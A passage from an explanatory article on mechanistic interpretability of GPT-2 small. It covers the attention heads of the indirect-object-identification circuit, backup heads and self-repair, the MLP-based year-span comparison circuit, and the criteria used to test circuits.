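| John and Mary, Mary | original (+1) | inverted (−1) | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary, John | inverted (−1) | original (+1) | −0.99 | −1.32 |
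| Alice and Bob, Alice | inverted (−1) | unrelated (0) | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John, Mary | inverted (−1) | inverted (−1) | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The fitted values come from a simple formula,

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok,

where the two variables take the values in brackets. The position signal thus has more than twice the weight of the token signal. Inverting it alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". Inverting both makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", although every word of the prompt is unchanged.

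Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the fitted ones, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding about 0.28 to every fitted value would remove most of the error, so some part of the model outside these four heads may slightly favour the right name regardless of the two signals.

It was less clear what the position signal encodes. When the researchers lengthened the start of the altered sentences but kept the two mentions of the name equally far apart, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 compared with 3.56), which rules out absolute position. They expected the signal to encode mostly the distance between the two mentions, but the order of the names in the opening pair would explain the result equally well.

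Later work favours the view that the signal represents the order of the names. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split an activation into a small number of interpretable parts, and proposed that the signal encodes whether the repeated name comes before or after the "and" joining the two names. Replacing "and" with "alongside" in the patched-in prompts damaged performance. Three other changes, made together, kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" and preserved 93% of the average logit difference, even though the prompts were almost entirely different. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) similarly describes the main part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to the first, or the second, name in the opening clause.

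### How the model detects the repetition

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", but their output depends on where the first one was. Some earlier head must therefore have brought that information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues ran path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values and identified four heads.

Two of the heads, 0.1 and 3.0, are the Duplicate Token Heads. They attend from the second "John" directly to the first. To test whether they also match repeated tokens outside the task, the researchers ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Both were among the top three heads for attending from a token to its earlier occurrence.

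The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Induction heads attend this way when they continue repeated text. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to label each token with the one before it, and path patching into the keys at "went" identified 2.2 and 4.11 as two of these earlier heads. On the random sequences, 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction attention pattern and among the top twenty for raising the logit of the token that came next.

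Here, though, copying the next word would wrongly predict "went", so the circuit instead uses the Induction Heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from sentences with a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The position signal therefore comes from these earlier heads. The token signal probably has a simpler source, because the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and can read the name there.

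Three more heads had an effect through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, which help determine where the S-Inhibition Heads attend. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble Induction Heads and 0.10 resembles a Duplicate Token Head, but all three have more diffuse attention patterns. The researchers classed them as "fuzzy" members of those groups and suggested that they strengthen the position signal. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random sequences. In ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, and to the earlier mention when that token is a repeated name.

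### One sentence through the circuit

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works as follows.

1. At "went", the Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11) attend to the first "John" and write information about it into the residual stream.
2. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John". The Induction Heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) match the second "John" with the information at "went". Both classes record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
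3. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and bring forward the name and its earlier place.
4. At the same position, the Name Movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) use this information in their queries. They attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and copy "Mary" towards the output.
5. The Negative Name Movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary", and lower its logit somewhat.
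6. The remaining eight heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) have small direct effects. These are the Backup Name Mover Heads.

The unembedding then gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The 26 heads still reproduce most of the full model's logit difference when all other heads are mean-ablated.

### Why some heads lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the Negative Name Movers help the model hedge. Training penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, so a head that lowers the model's confidence in its leading answer could reduce the average loss.

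In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that it has a more specific role, which they named copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Copy suppression happens only when the model is already predicting a token that occurs earlier in the text.

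The head's weights fit this description. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how 10.7 would change the logits if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated which earlier token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it was an earlier copy of the same token.

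They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. From each earlier position, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the prediction of the token at that position, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This test is much broader than the IOI sentences, and it explains what the head does in them. The Name Movers predict "Mary", and 10.7 lowers that prediction because "Mary" is already in the prompt. The head would do the same to most copied words, whether or not they named a recipient.

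McDougall and colleagues found partial support for the hedging idea, since head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence while most other heads increase it. They warn that this may be a side effect, and that such heads may instead form during training to correct earlier heads that copy too much.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives the second explanation some support. Dahiya and Blondin used IOI sentences to test Pythia, a family of open models, at different points in training. After 2,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, because a group of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output. At that point, the head that later lowers the repeated name's logit the most gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. Copying also developed before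 suppression in two separately trained GPT-2 models. The Pythia head is only loosely comparable to 10.7, since it lowers the wrong name's logit and so helps with the task. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why copying develops first.

### The backup heads

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar roles, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some Name Movers. To check, they knocked out the three they had found, all at once. These heads had the largest direct effects in favour of the right name, but knocking them out reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

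When the researchers repeated the path patching with the three heads knocked out, several heads that had contributed slightly before became the main contributors, and head 10.7 changed from lowering the logit difference to raising it. The researchers picked the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class, and named them Backup Name Movers. They describe the cut-off as arbitrary.

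Four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like the Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the repeated name, and head 9.7 attends to that name's second mention and lowers its logit.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment in their own set-up. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest. They also tried to find the backups automatically by ranking heads. Ranking them by the damage from removing each one alone barely worked, and placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. Ranking them by how much this damage grew once the Name Movers were gone did so 94% of the time. A researcher who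 tests heads only in the intact model is therefore likely to miss most of the backups.

### Why later parts compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way might learn to keep working when a part fails.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. They gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' contributions to the top token's logit changed. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70% of the replaced layer's lost contribution. Later attention layers contributed more, and late MLP layers that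 normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. Compensation evidently doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2.

The effect also extends beyond names and facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose.

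Some of this repair needs no backup at all. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation divides everything else by a smaller factor. If S is the factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, and no later component changes its output, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect.

If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Normalisation probably matters less for the IOI result, because rescaling widens the gap between two names by the same 2%, which adds only 0.07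 to a logit difference of 3.5. Gong and colleagues found that holding normalisation fixed made the backup heads easier to identify.

Copy suppression accounts for a larger share in the IOI task. Without the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues summed the changes in every later head's contribution after removing the Name Movers, and attributed 39% of the total to heads 10.7 and 11.10. The weaker suppression also explains why 10.7 stopped lowering the logit difference in the original knockout, but not why its effect became positive.

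The Backup Name Movers respond differently. McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that the Name Movers' output makes the backups attend less to the name just copied. Without that output, the backups attend to the name more and so copy it more. Exactly what they respond to is unclear. Removing the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary", from their input left most backups' contributions almost unchanged.

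Rushing and Nanda doubt that the backups are a separate kind of head. These heads also move names in ordinary text, and they did so in the IOI task when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. On this view, several heads can move names, and the earliest ones usually do it and leave a sign that it is done. If so, many other kinds of head should also show repair, but the evidence for that is weaker. Induction and Previous Token Heads, for instance, don't seem to have backups.

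In late 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is mostly a counterweight already present in the intact model. They varied a component's signal in steps, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to the value for the opposite answer, rather than simply deleting the component. A true backup would stay inactive until the signal fell far enough, while a counterweight would respond in proportion. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded in proportion, and all seven worked against the signal. This fits the negative heads well but leaves three heads unexplained, and most of the paper's evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models.

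Results from Pythia suggest that at least two mechanisms are involved. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports experiments on heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Removing ten such heads one at a time from the 410-million-parameter model increased the backups' contribution and reduced copy suppression almost to zero. Cutting only the heads' direct connections to selected later heads had little effect on the backups, so the backups must depend on something besides that direct input.

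Model components often oppose one another even when none have been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the output of the layer before it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

### Repeating the other name

If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right answer as well should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two people are introduced and before John hands something over. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John, so the prompt was equally long but mentioned Mary only once.

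| Prompt | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, as predicted, and the control shows that the extra length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede, though, that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The model also did better than the simple procedure, which would discard every repeated name and have none left to choose. The model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time. In these prompts the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the researchers did not work out how the model then chooses between the two names.

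### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues traced what the S-Inhibition Heads write, but did not explain why those heads attend to the second "John". They also did not establish how the Induction Heads' output comes to serve as a pointer, or confirm from the weights that the Duplicate Token Heads detect matching tokens. They looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some of them attended to neither name.

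The largest gap in this explanation is the MLP layers. The researchers concentrated on attention heads because only heads can move information between positions, and they left all 12 MLP layers running normally in every test of the circuit. When they knocked out one MLP layer at a time, only the first had a large effect, and removing it made the wrong name more likely than the right one. This layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective representation of each token, and the Name Movers' copy scores are also calculated from the residual stream just after it.

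Knocking out any one of the other 11 layers had little effect, but knocking out all 11 reduced the logit difference to −1.1. Those layers must therefore contribute something the heads need. Testing them one at a time hides this, much as testing the Name Movers alone hides the backups.

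## How does GPT-2 small complete a year span?

GPT-2 small relies mainly on its MLP layers to complete a year span. Hanna and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, where four MLP layers use it to raise the scores of later years. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", these are the endings above 32.

### Usable years and two scores

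Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY is the year within it. The noun is one of 120 words for things that can last, such as "siege", "marriage" and "voyage".

The tokeniser restricts the choice of years. It encodes "1700" as a single token, not as "17" followed by "00", so "00" would be an unnatural ending for a prompt that stops after "17". The researchers therefore excluded all single-token years, including multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending that GPT-2 could naturally produce. This left 768 start years between 1000 and 1899.

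Besides the probability difference, Hanna and colleagues used a second score, the cutoff sharpness. If p(*y*) is the probability of the two-digit ending *y*, then

probability difference = Σ p(*y*) over *y* > YY − Σ p(*y*) over *y* ≤ YY,

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1).

For a war that began in 1732, the cutoff sharpness is the probability of "33" minus that of "31". Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. With that probability difference, valid endings got between 82% and 91% of the total probability on average, depending on how much went to tokens other than two-digit years. The model's top prediction was valid for every prompt.

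GPT-2's probabilities jump immediately after the start year. A model could do well on the first score without such a sharp cutoff, so the researchers added the second to check whether an altered model still had one. The probabilities drop again 15 to 20 years later, probably because the wars and dynasties in the training text seldom lasted longer. The model's predictions therefore reflect both a comparison of numbers and the typical length of such events.

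### Tracing the circuit backwards

The researchers began at the logits and path patched each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn, at the final position, changing only the edge from that component to the logits. They used a smaller set of 490 prompts, along with corrupted prompts in which the start year ends in 01. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

To find out how the start year reaches these four layers, the researchers took each of them as the receiver, starting with the last. MLP 10 affects the output both directly and through MLP 11, so for that layer they patched both routes at once. They found these connections:

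- MLP 11 relies mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
- MLP 10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
- MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
- MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

Many of the heads also had weak direct effects on the logits, so the circuit includes those edges too.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the connections without patching. Their method holds the attention weights and neuron activations from a single run fixed, then works backwards from the output, dividing the credit for it among the components that contributed. Components in layer 0 get a lot of credit on any prompt, so the useful comparison leaves them out. With layer 0 excluded, the highest-ranked component that Hanna and colleagues had named was in the top four for each of four claims about which components feed which, out of pools of 17 to 60 components.

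Scoring a group by its best member is lenient, and some individual connections ranked low. Head 5.5 ranked second among the inputs to MLP 8, but head 8.8 ranked only 31st. MLP 8 was the largest input to MLP 9 but only the 27th largest to MLP 11. These ranks suggest that the circuit's edges differ a lot in importance. They don't refute the patching results, because a component can contribute little and still matter causally.

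### How the start year reaches the end

At the final position, the circuit's heads attend to the last two digits of the start year. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also Induction Heads in the IOI circuit, which probably explains how they find the right token. The prompt ends with the second "17", so an induction head there attends to the token after the first "17", which is "32" in our example.

The information the heads copy matters more than small changes in their attention patterns. Computing their values from the corrupted input eliminated the circuit's performance, while computing their queries and keys from it reduced performance by 15%. The values depend mostly on the outputs of MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at the start year's position.

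To see what the heads write, Hanna and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It applies the unembedding matrix, which the model itself uses only on the final residual stream, to a vector from earlier in the model. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = vector · W_U,

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, to read off what a larger GPT-2 model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. Partway through "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the model's best guess was at first "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive".

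A matrix made for the last layer need not work on earlier ones. According to Nostalgebraist, it does because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same directions meaningful throughout. The logit lens still shows only what can be expressed as token scores, and it works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

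Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output separately. Because this ignores layer normalisation, which could distort the scores, they repeated the analysis by patching each component's direct path to the logits and measuring the change. The patterns differed only in size.

On a grid of the scores, with start years down the side and possible endings along the top, the heads produce a diagonal line because the ending that stands out is the start year itself. After "1732", the heads write something close to "32". That isn't a valid answer, since the war must end after 1732, so the MLP layers have to convert it into a preference for everything above 32.

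*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) classes head 9.1 as a successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as numbers or months. If it does the same here, it also adds to the score of "33", the first number above the cutoff.

### From one year to all later years

The grid for MLP 8 shows a diagonal much like that of the heads. In the grids for MLPs 9 and 10, scores are high for all end years after the start year, which form a triangle. MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which may keep the model from predicting an event that lasts too long.

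MLP 8 matters a lot even though its output doesn't favour later years. The researchers explained this by patching each layer's direct path to the logits separately from its paths through later MLP layers.

| Layer | Fall in performance, direct path patched | Fall in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 mainly affects the output through later layers, MLP 10 mainly writes to the output directly, and MLP 9 does both about equally. MLP 11 is the last layer, so all of its effect is direct. The comparison therefore happens gradually over several layers.

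### Inside MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path to the logits from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons. They found that most could take their activations from the corrupted prompt with almost no effect on performance. They then applied the logit lens to the neurons that did affect performance.

Each neuron has a fixed vector of output weights, which the model multiplies by the neuron's activation. Its contribution to the logit of ending *y* is therefore

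contribution(YY, *y*) = a(YY) · u(*y*),

where a(YY) is the neuron's activation for start year YY, and u(*y*) is the score that its output weights give to *y* under the logit lens. The start year can make the whole pattern of scores stronger, weaker or reversed, but can't change its shape.

One neuron can't compute greater-than alone. Suppose a neuron produces the right step between "32" and "33" when the start year is 1732. Assuming its activation is positive, u(33) must be larger than u(32). When the start year is 1760, both endings are wrong and there should be no step between them, so the activation must be zero. But a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing, so it can't produce the step needed between "60" and "61".

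Two neurons can do better than one because together they can change the cutoff with the start year. For example, one neuron might always be active and raise the endings above 50, while another raises the endings from 21 to 50 but is active only for early start years. For a start year of 1720, both are active and together raise all the endings above 20. For 1750, only the first is active, so only the endings above 50 are raised. With more neurons, the cutoff can move in smaller steps.

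The real neurons are messier, but some behave similarly. The fourth most important one raises late endings whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers all endings when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century, where few right answers remain.

None of the top ten neurons computes greater-than alone, but their summed contributions roughly do. Patching all ten at once gave a similar result to adding up their separate effects. The sum of the top 100 or 200 is sharper, with a consistent jump between the start year and the year after it. The researchers studied MLP 10 most closely, and report that the other MLP layers also spread the operation over many neurons.

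### Running the circuit alone

To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues ran most of the model on the corrupted prompts and let the real start year through only along the circuit's edges. The four MLP layers thus received correct information from the circuit and misleading information from everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original, although the rounded scores give 89.0%.

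In this test, everything that feeds the heads ran on the real prompt. The researchers also tested a fuller circuit that goes back to the input tokens. In that circuit, the heads' keys and values could get the real start year only through MLPs 0 to 3 and the three heads in layer 0, while the heads' queries still had entirely clean input. This version scored 71.5%, so the added restriction lowered the score only slightly.

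Both circuits had a sharper cutoff than the full model, at 8% for the first and 10.5% for the second, compared with 6.0%. Components outside the circuit must therefore normally blur the boundary somewhat. The circuit's other score is close to the full model's.

The reversed test gave the circuit the corrupted prompts and the rest of the model the real ones. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so GPT-2 gave invalid endings more probability than valid ones. The score is probably negative, instead of close to zero, because the model behaves as if the event had started in year 01. It then gives more probability to the first couple of decades of the century, and most of those years come before the real start. Any information about the start year that remains outside the circuit is evidently too weak to correct this.

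### When the circuit works and when it misfires

These results all come from one template, so the circuit might have been specific to sentences about how long something lasted. The researchers therefore tried other prompts that end partway through a number. Where GPT-2 favoured larger numbers, they ran the year-span circuit alone and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 favours | Recovered by the year-span circuit |
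|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | endings above YY (right) | 98.8% |
| A price range for a luxury good, from 17YY dollars to 17 | endings above YY (right) | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | endings above YY (right) | 67.8% |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | endings above YY (wrong) | over 90% |
| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | endings above YY (wrong) | over 90% |

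For the list of years, MLP 8 also relied on MLP 7, which in turn relied on heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these three components raised the recovered performance from 67.8% to 90.3%. The price range is perhaps the more interesting success, since it has nothing to do with dates. However, its numbers still begin with 17 and the answer is still a two-digit token, so all of these prompts closely resemble the original.

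In the last two rows, the right answer is a smaller number, and GPT-2 gets it wrong by using the same circuit. Patching the circuit's components with corrupted input improved performance on these prompts, which is good evidence that the circuit causes the mistake. The circuit also contributes to a more general tendency. After a short list of random numbers from the same century, GPT-2 mostly continues with a number larger than the last one. This tendency fades as the list grows and is gone by about 20 numbers. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a similar "greater-than bias", in which a language model is much more likely to answer with numbers above those in the prompt than below them.

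GPT-2 didn't use the circuit on other prompts where it would have helped. It always completed "17YY is smaller than 17" with YY. Given the decreasing list "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", it spread its predictions about evenly above and below YY. On this list and on one that went up by two each time, the model relied on entirely different heads and MLP layers. A context that resembles a range or a rising sequence therefore seems to trigger the circuit, whether or not a larger number is the right answer.

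### A lookup table or a general rule?

The circuit could work in two ways. GPT-2 might represent years as points along a scale and compare their positions, which would be a general method. Or the MLP layers might have memorised which endings come later for each start year, in which case the attention heads would only supply the start year to look up.

Hanna and colleagues found some signs that GPT-2 small represents years on a scale. They ran the model on one prompt for each of 97 start years and analyzed its activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The inputs to MLP 8, plotted along the top two directions, form a curve with the years in order. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, has the same arrangement, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, does not. The embeddings of the two-digit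 tokens already have much of this order, although the years 02 to 09 form a separate cluster in them.

They could not show that the model uses this order. Removing the directions found by the analysis barely changed performance. They then removed the start year from the heads' output with LEACE, a method that erases all the information a linear model could use to predict a chosen property. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%.

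The paper calls this only slightly lower, but a loss of 17 points is about a fifth of the score, so the erased information seems to have been somewhat useful. The remaining 64.7% is also hard to interpret, because MLP layers are nonlinear and may be able to use information about the year that no linear method can detect.

The principal components may have failed because the most visible directions are not always the ones that later layers use. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) gives an example from a tiny attention model trained to report the largest number so far. A linear probe could read a number's value almost perfectly, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the one that controlled the comparison. The controlling direction in that model was the first principal component, however, so this result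 doesn't explain the failure in GPT-2.

Researchers have since found better causal evidence in larger models. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) studied questions such as which of two people was born first, and intervened on a small set of directions that predict the model's answer. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out more of the mechanism in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They asked the model for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's internal vectors for numbers lie on a curve, but changing a vector along a single straight direction was enough to change the answer. When they patched the activation for 60, from a prompt comparing 60 and 10, into a prompt comparing 3 and 10, the model answered "3". The patch had changed which position the model treated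 as holding the larger number, and the model then copied the number in that position.

In Qwen, one attention head brings the first number to the position of the second, and the residual stream adds the two. Six neurons in the next MLP layer respond to limited ranges of the numbers, and six in the layer after that combine the results into an overall comparison. This resembles GPT-2, where heads move the number and MLP neurons each handle part of the range. But the experiments mostly show that these directions are sufficient to change Qwen's answer, not that they are necessary, and they can't establish whether the same is true of GPT-2.

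Hanna and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They don't consider it a general method because the model can't handle "less than" or "equal to", and because they found no causal role for the ordered representations. But they think it is more than simple memorisation, since GPT-2 recognises several kinds of context, picks out the relevant number and applies the same mechanism each time.

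The neurons in MLP 10 are also evidence against the simplest kind of table, with a separate entry for every start year. The sum of ten neurons approximates greater-than, but ten neurons could not hold 97 such entries. Evidence from later work with learned features is mixed. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found features that cover ranges of years, while Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports some so narrow that they look like "special-case lookups". Most plausibly, GPT-2 has learned many overlapping rules of thumb, each linking a range of start years to a range of endings. Added together, they behave like a comparison for two-digit years, and there is little reason to expect them to work for other kinds of numbers.

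## How are circuits tested, and how well does the IOI circuit do?

Hanna and colleagues judged their year-span circuit mainly by running it alone and measuring how much of GPT-2's behaviour remained. Wang and colleagues did the same with the IOI circuit, but they had learned from the backup heads that a circuit can perform a task alone and still leave out parts that the model uses. They therefore set three criteria, called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers have mostly kept these names but changed the measurements. The IOI circuit passes the easier versions of these tests but fails the harder ones.

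### Three criteria

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when circuit C runs alone, with every head outside it set to its mean over sentences with three different names. F(M) is the average for the whole model. If C \ K stands for the circuit without a set of heads K, the criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
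- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Completeness means that the circuit and the model should behave alike when the same heads are knocked out of both. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so that the model succeeds if either one works. Say the logit difference is 3 when at least one works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure 3 for both the circuit and the model, which is perfect faithfulness. But if the researcher knocks out C₁ in both, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score for K = C₁ is therefore 3.

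Adding C₂ to the circuit solves this problem, but then every part looks useless, because removing any one part of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works. The minimality test therefore lets researchers knock out a set K of other heads first. With K = C₂, removing a part of C₁ lowers the score from 3 to 0.

### How the IOI circuit scores

The IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's average logit difference, falling 0.46 short of the model's 3.56. Completeness is harder to measure because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets and each whole class of heads, such as all the Name Movers. They also searched for subsets that produced a large gap between the circuit and the model, removing heads one at a time. At each step they drew ten candidates at random and removed the one that seemed to widen the gap most.

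The random subsets and whole classes gave small incompleteness scores, but the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets consists of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three different classes, and the researchers couldn't tell from such mixtures what the circuit was missing. Their definition of completeness requires a small score for every subset, so the circuit is incomplete by that definition, even though it behaves much like the model under typical knockouts.

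Every head passed the minimality test with a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but some barely did. Removing the backup head 9.0, after all the Name Movers and negative heads, lowered the circuit's logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, whereas removing head 0.1 after the other two Duplicate Token Heads lowered it from 1.90 to 0.60. The test is also lenient, because researchers may choose a different K for each head and a change in either direction counts. Removing Name Mover 9.6 after the other two Name Movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts as evidence that the circuit needs 9.6.

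Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, making it more faithful than the full circuit with half as many heads. This is probably because it omits both helpful and harmful heads, whose effects partly cancel. The naive circuit did much worse on completeness under random or class-wise knockouts, which left the model with a much higher logit difference than the naive circuit. The search for bad cases produced similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

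The 13 extra heads therefore make the circuit more complete, at least for ordinary knockouts. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to include them.

### Later versions of the scores

Wang and colleagues' 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. This gives the circuit credit for any logit difference that would remain without it, so later papers often subtract that baseline. In the version used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which works with any metric *m*,

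faithfulness = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅)),

where *m*(∅) is the score with everything ablated. The ratio is 0 if the circuit does no better than that, and 1 if it matches the full model. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5, the circuit's is 3.0, and the fully ablated model's is 0.5. Simple division gives the circuit 86%, but the normalised ratio is 2.5/3, or 83%.

To measure completeness on the same scale, one ablates the circuit, runs the rest of the model, and substitutes the resulting score for *m*(C). The ideal result is 0. This test detects the incompleteness in the OR example, because C₂ alone would score 1. But a single knockout can miss what Wang and colleagues' test of many subsets would find. For example, knocking out only the Name Movers reveals the backup heads missing from the naive IOI circuit. These backups probably depend on the S-Inhibition Heads to determine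 which name to copy, so knocking out the whole naive circuit would disable them too, and the circuit would seem complete.

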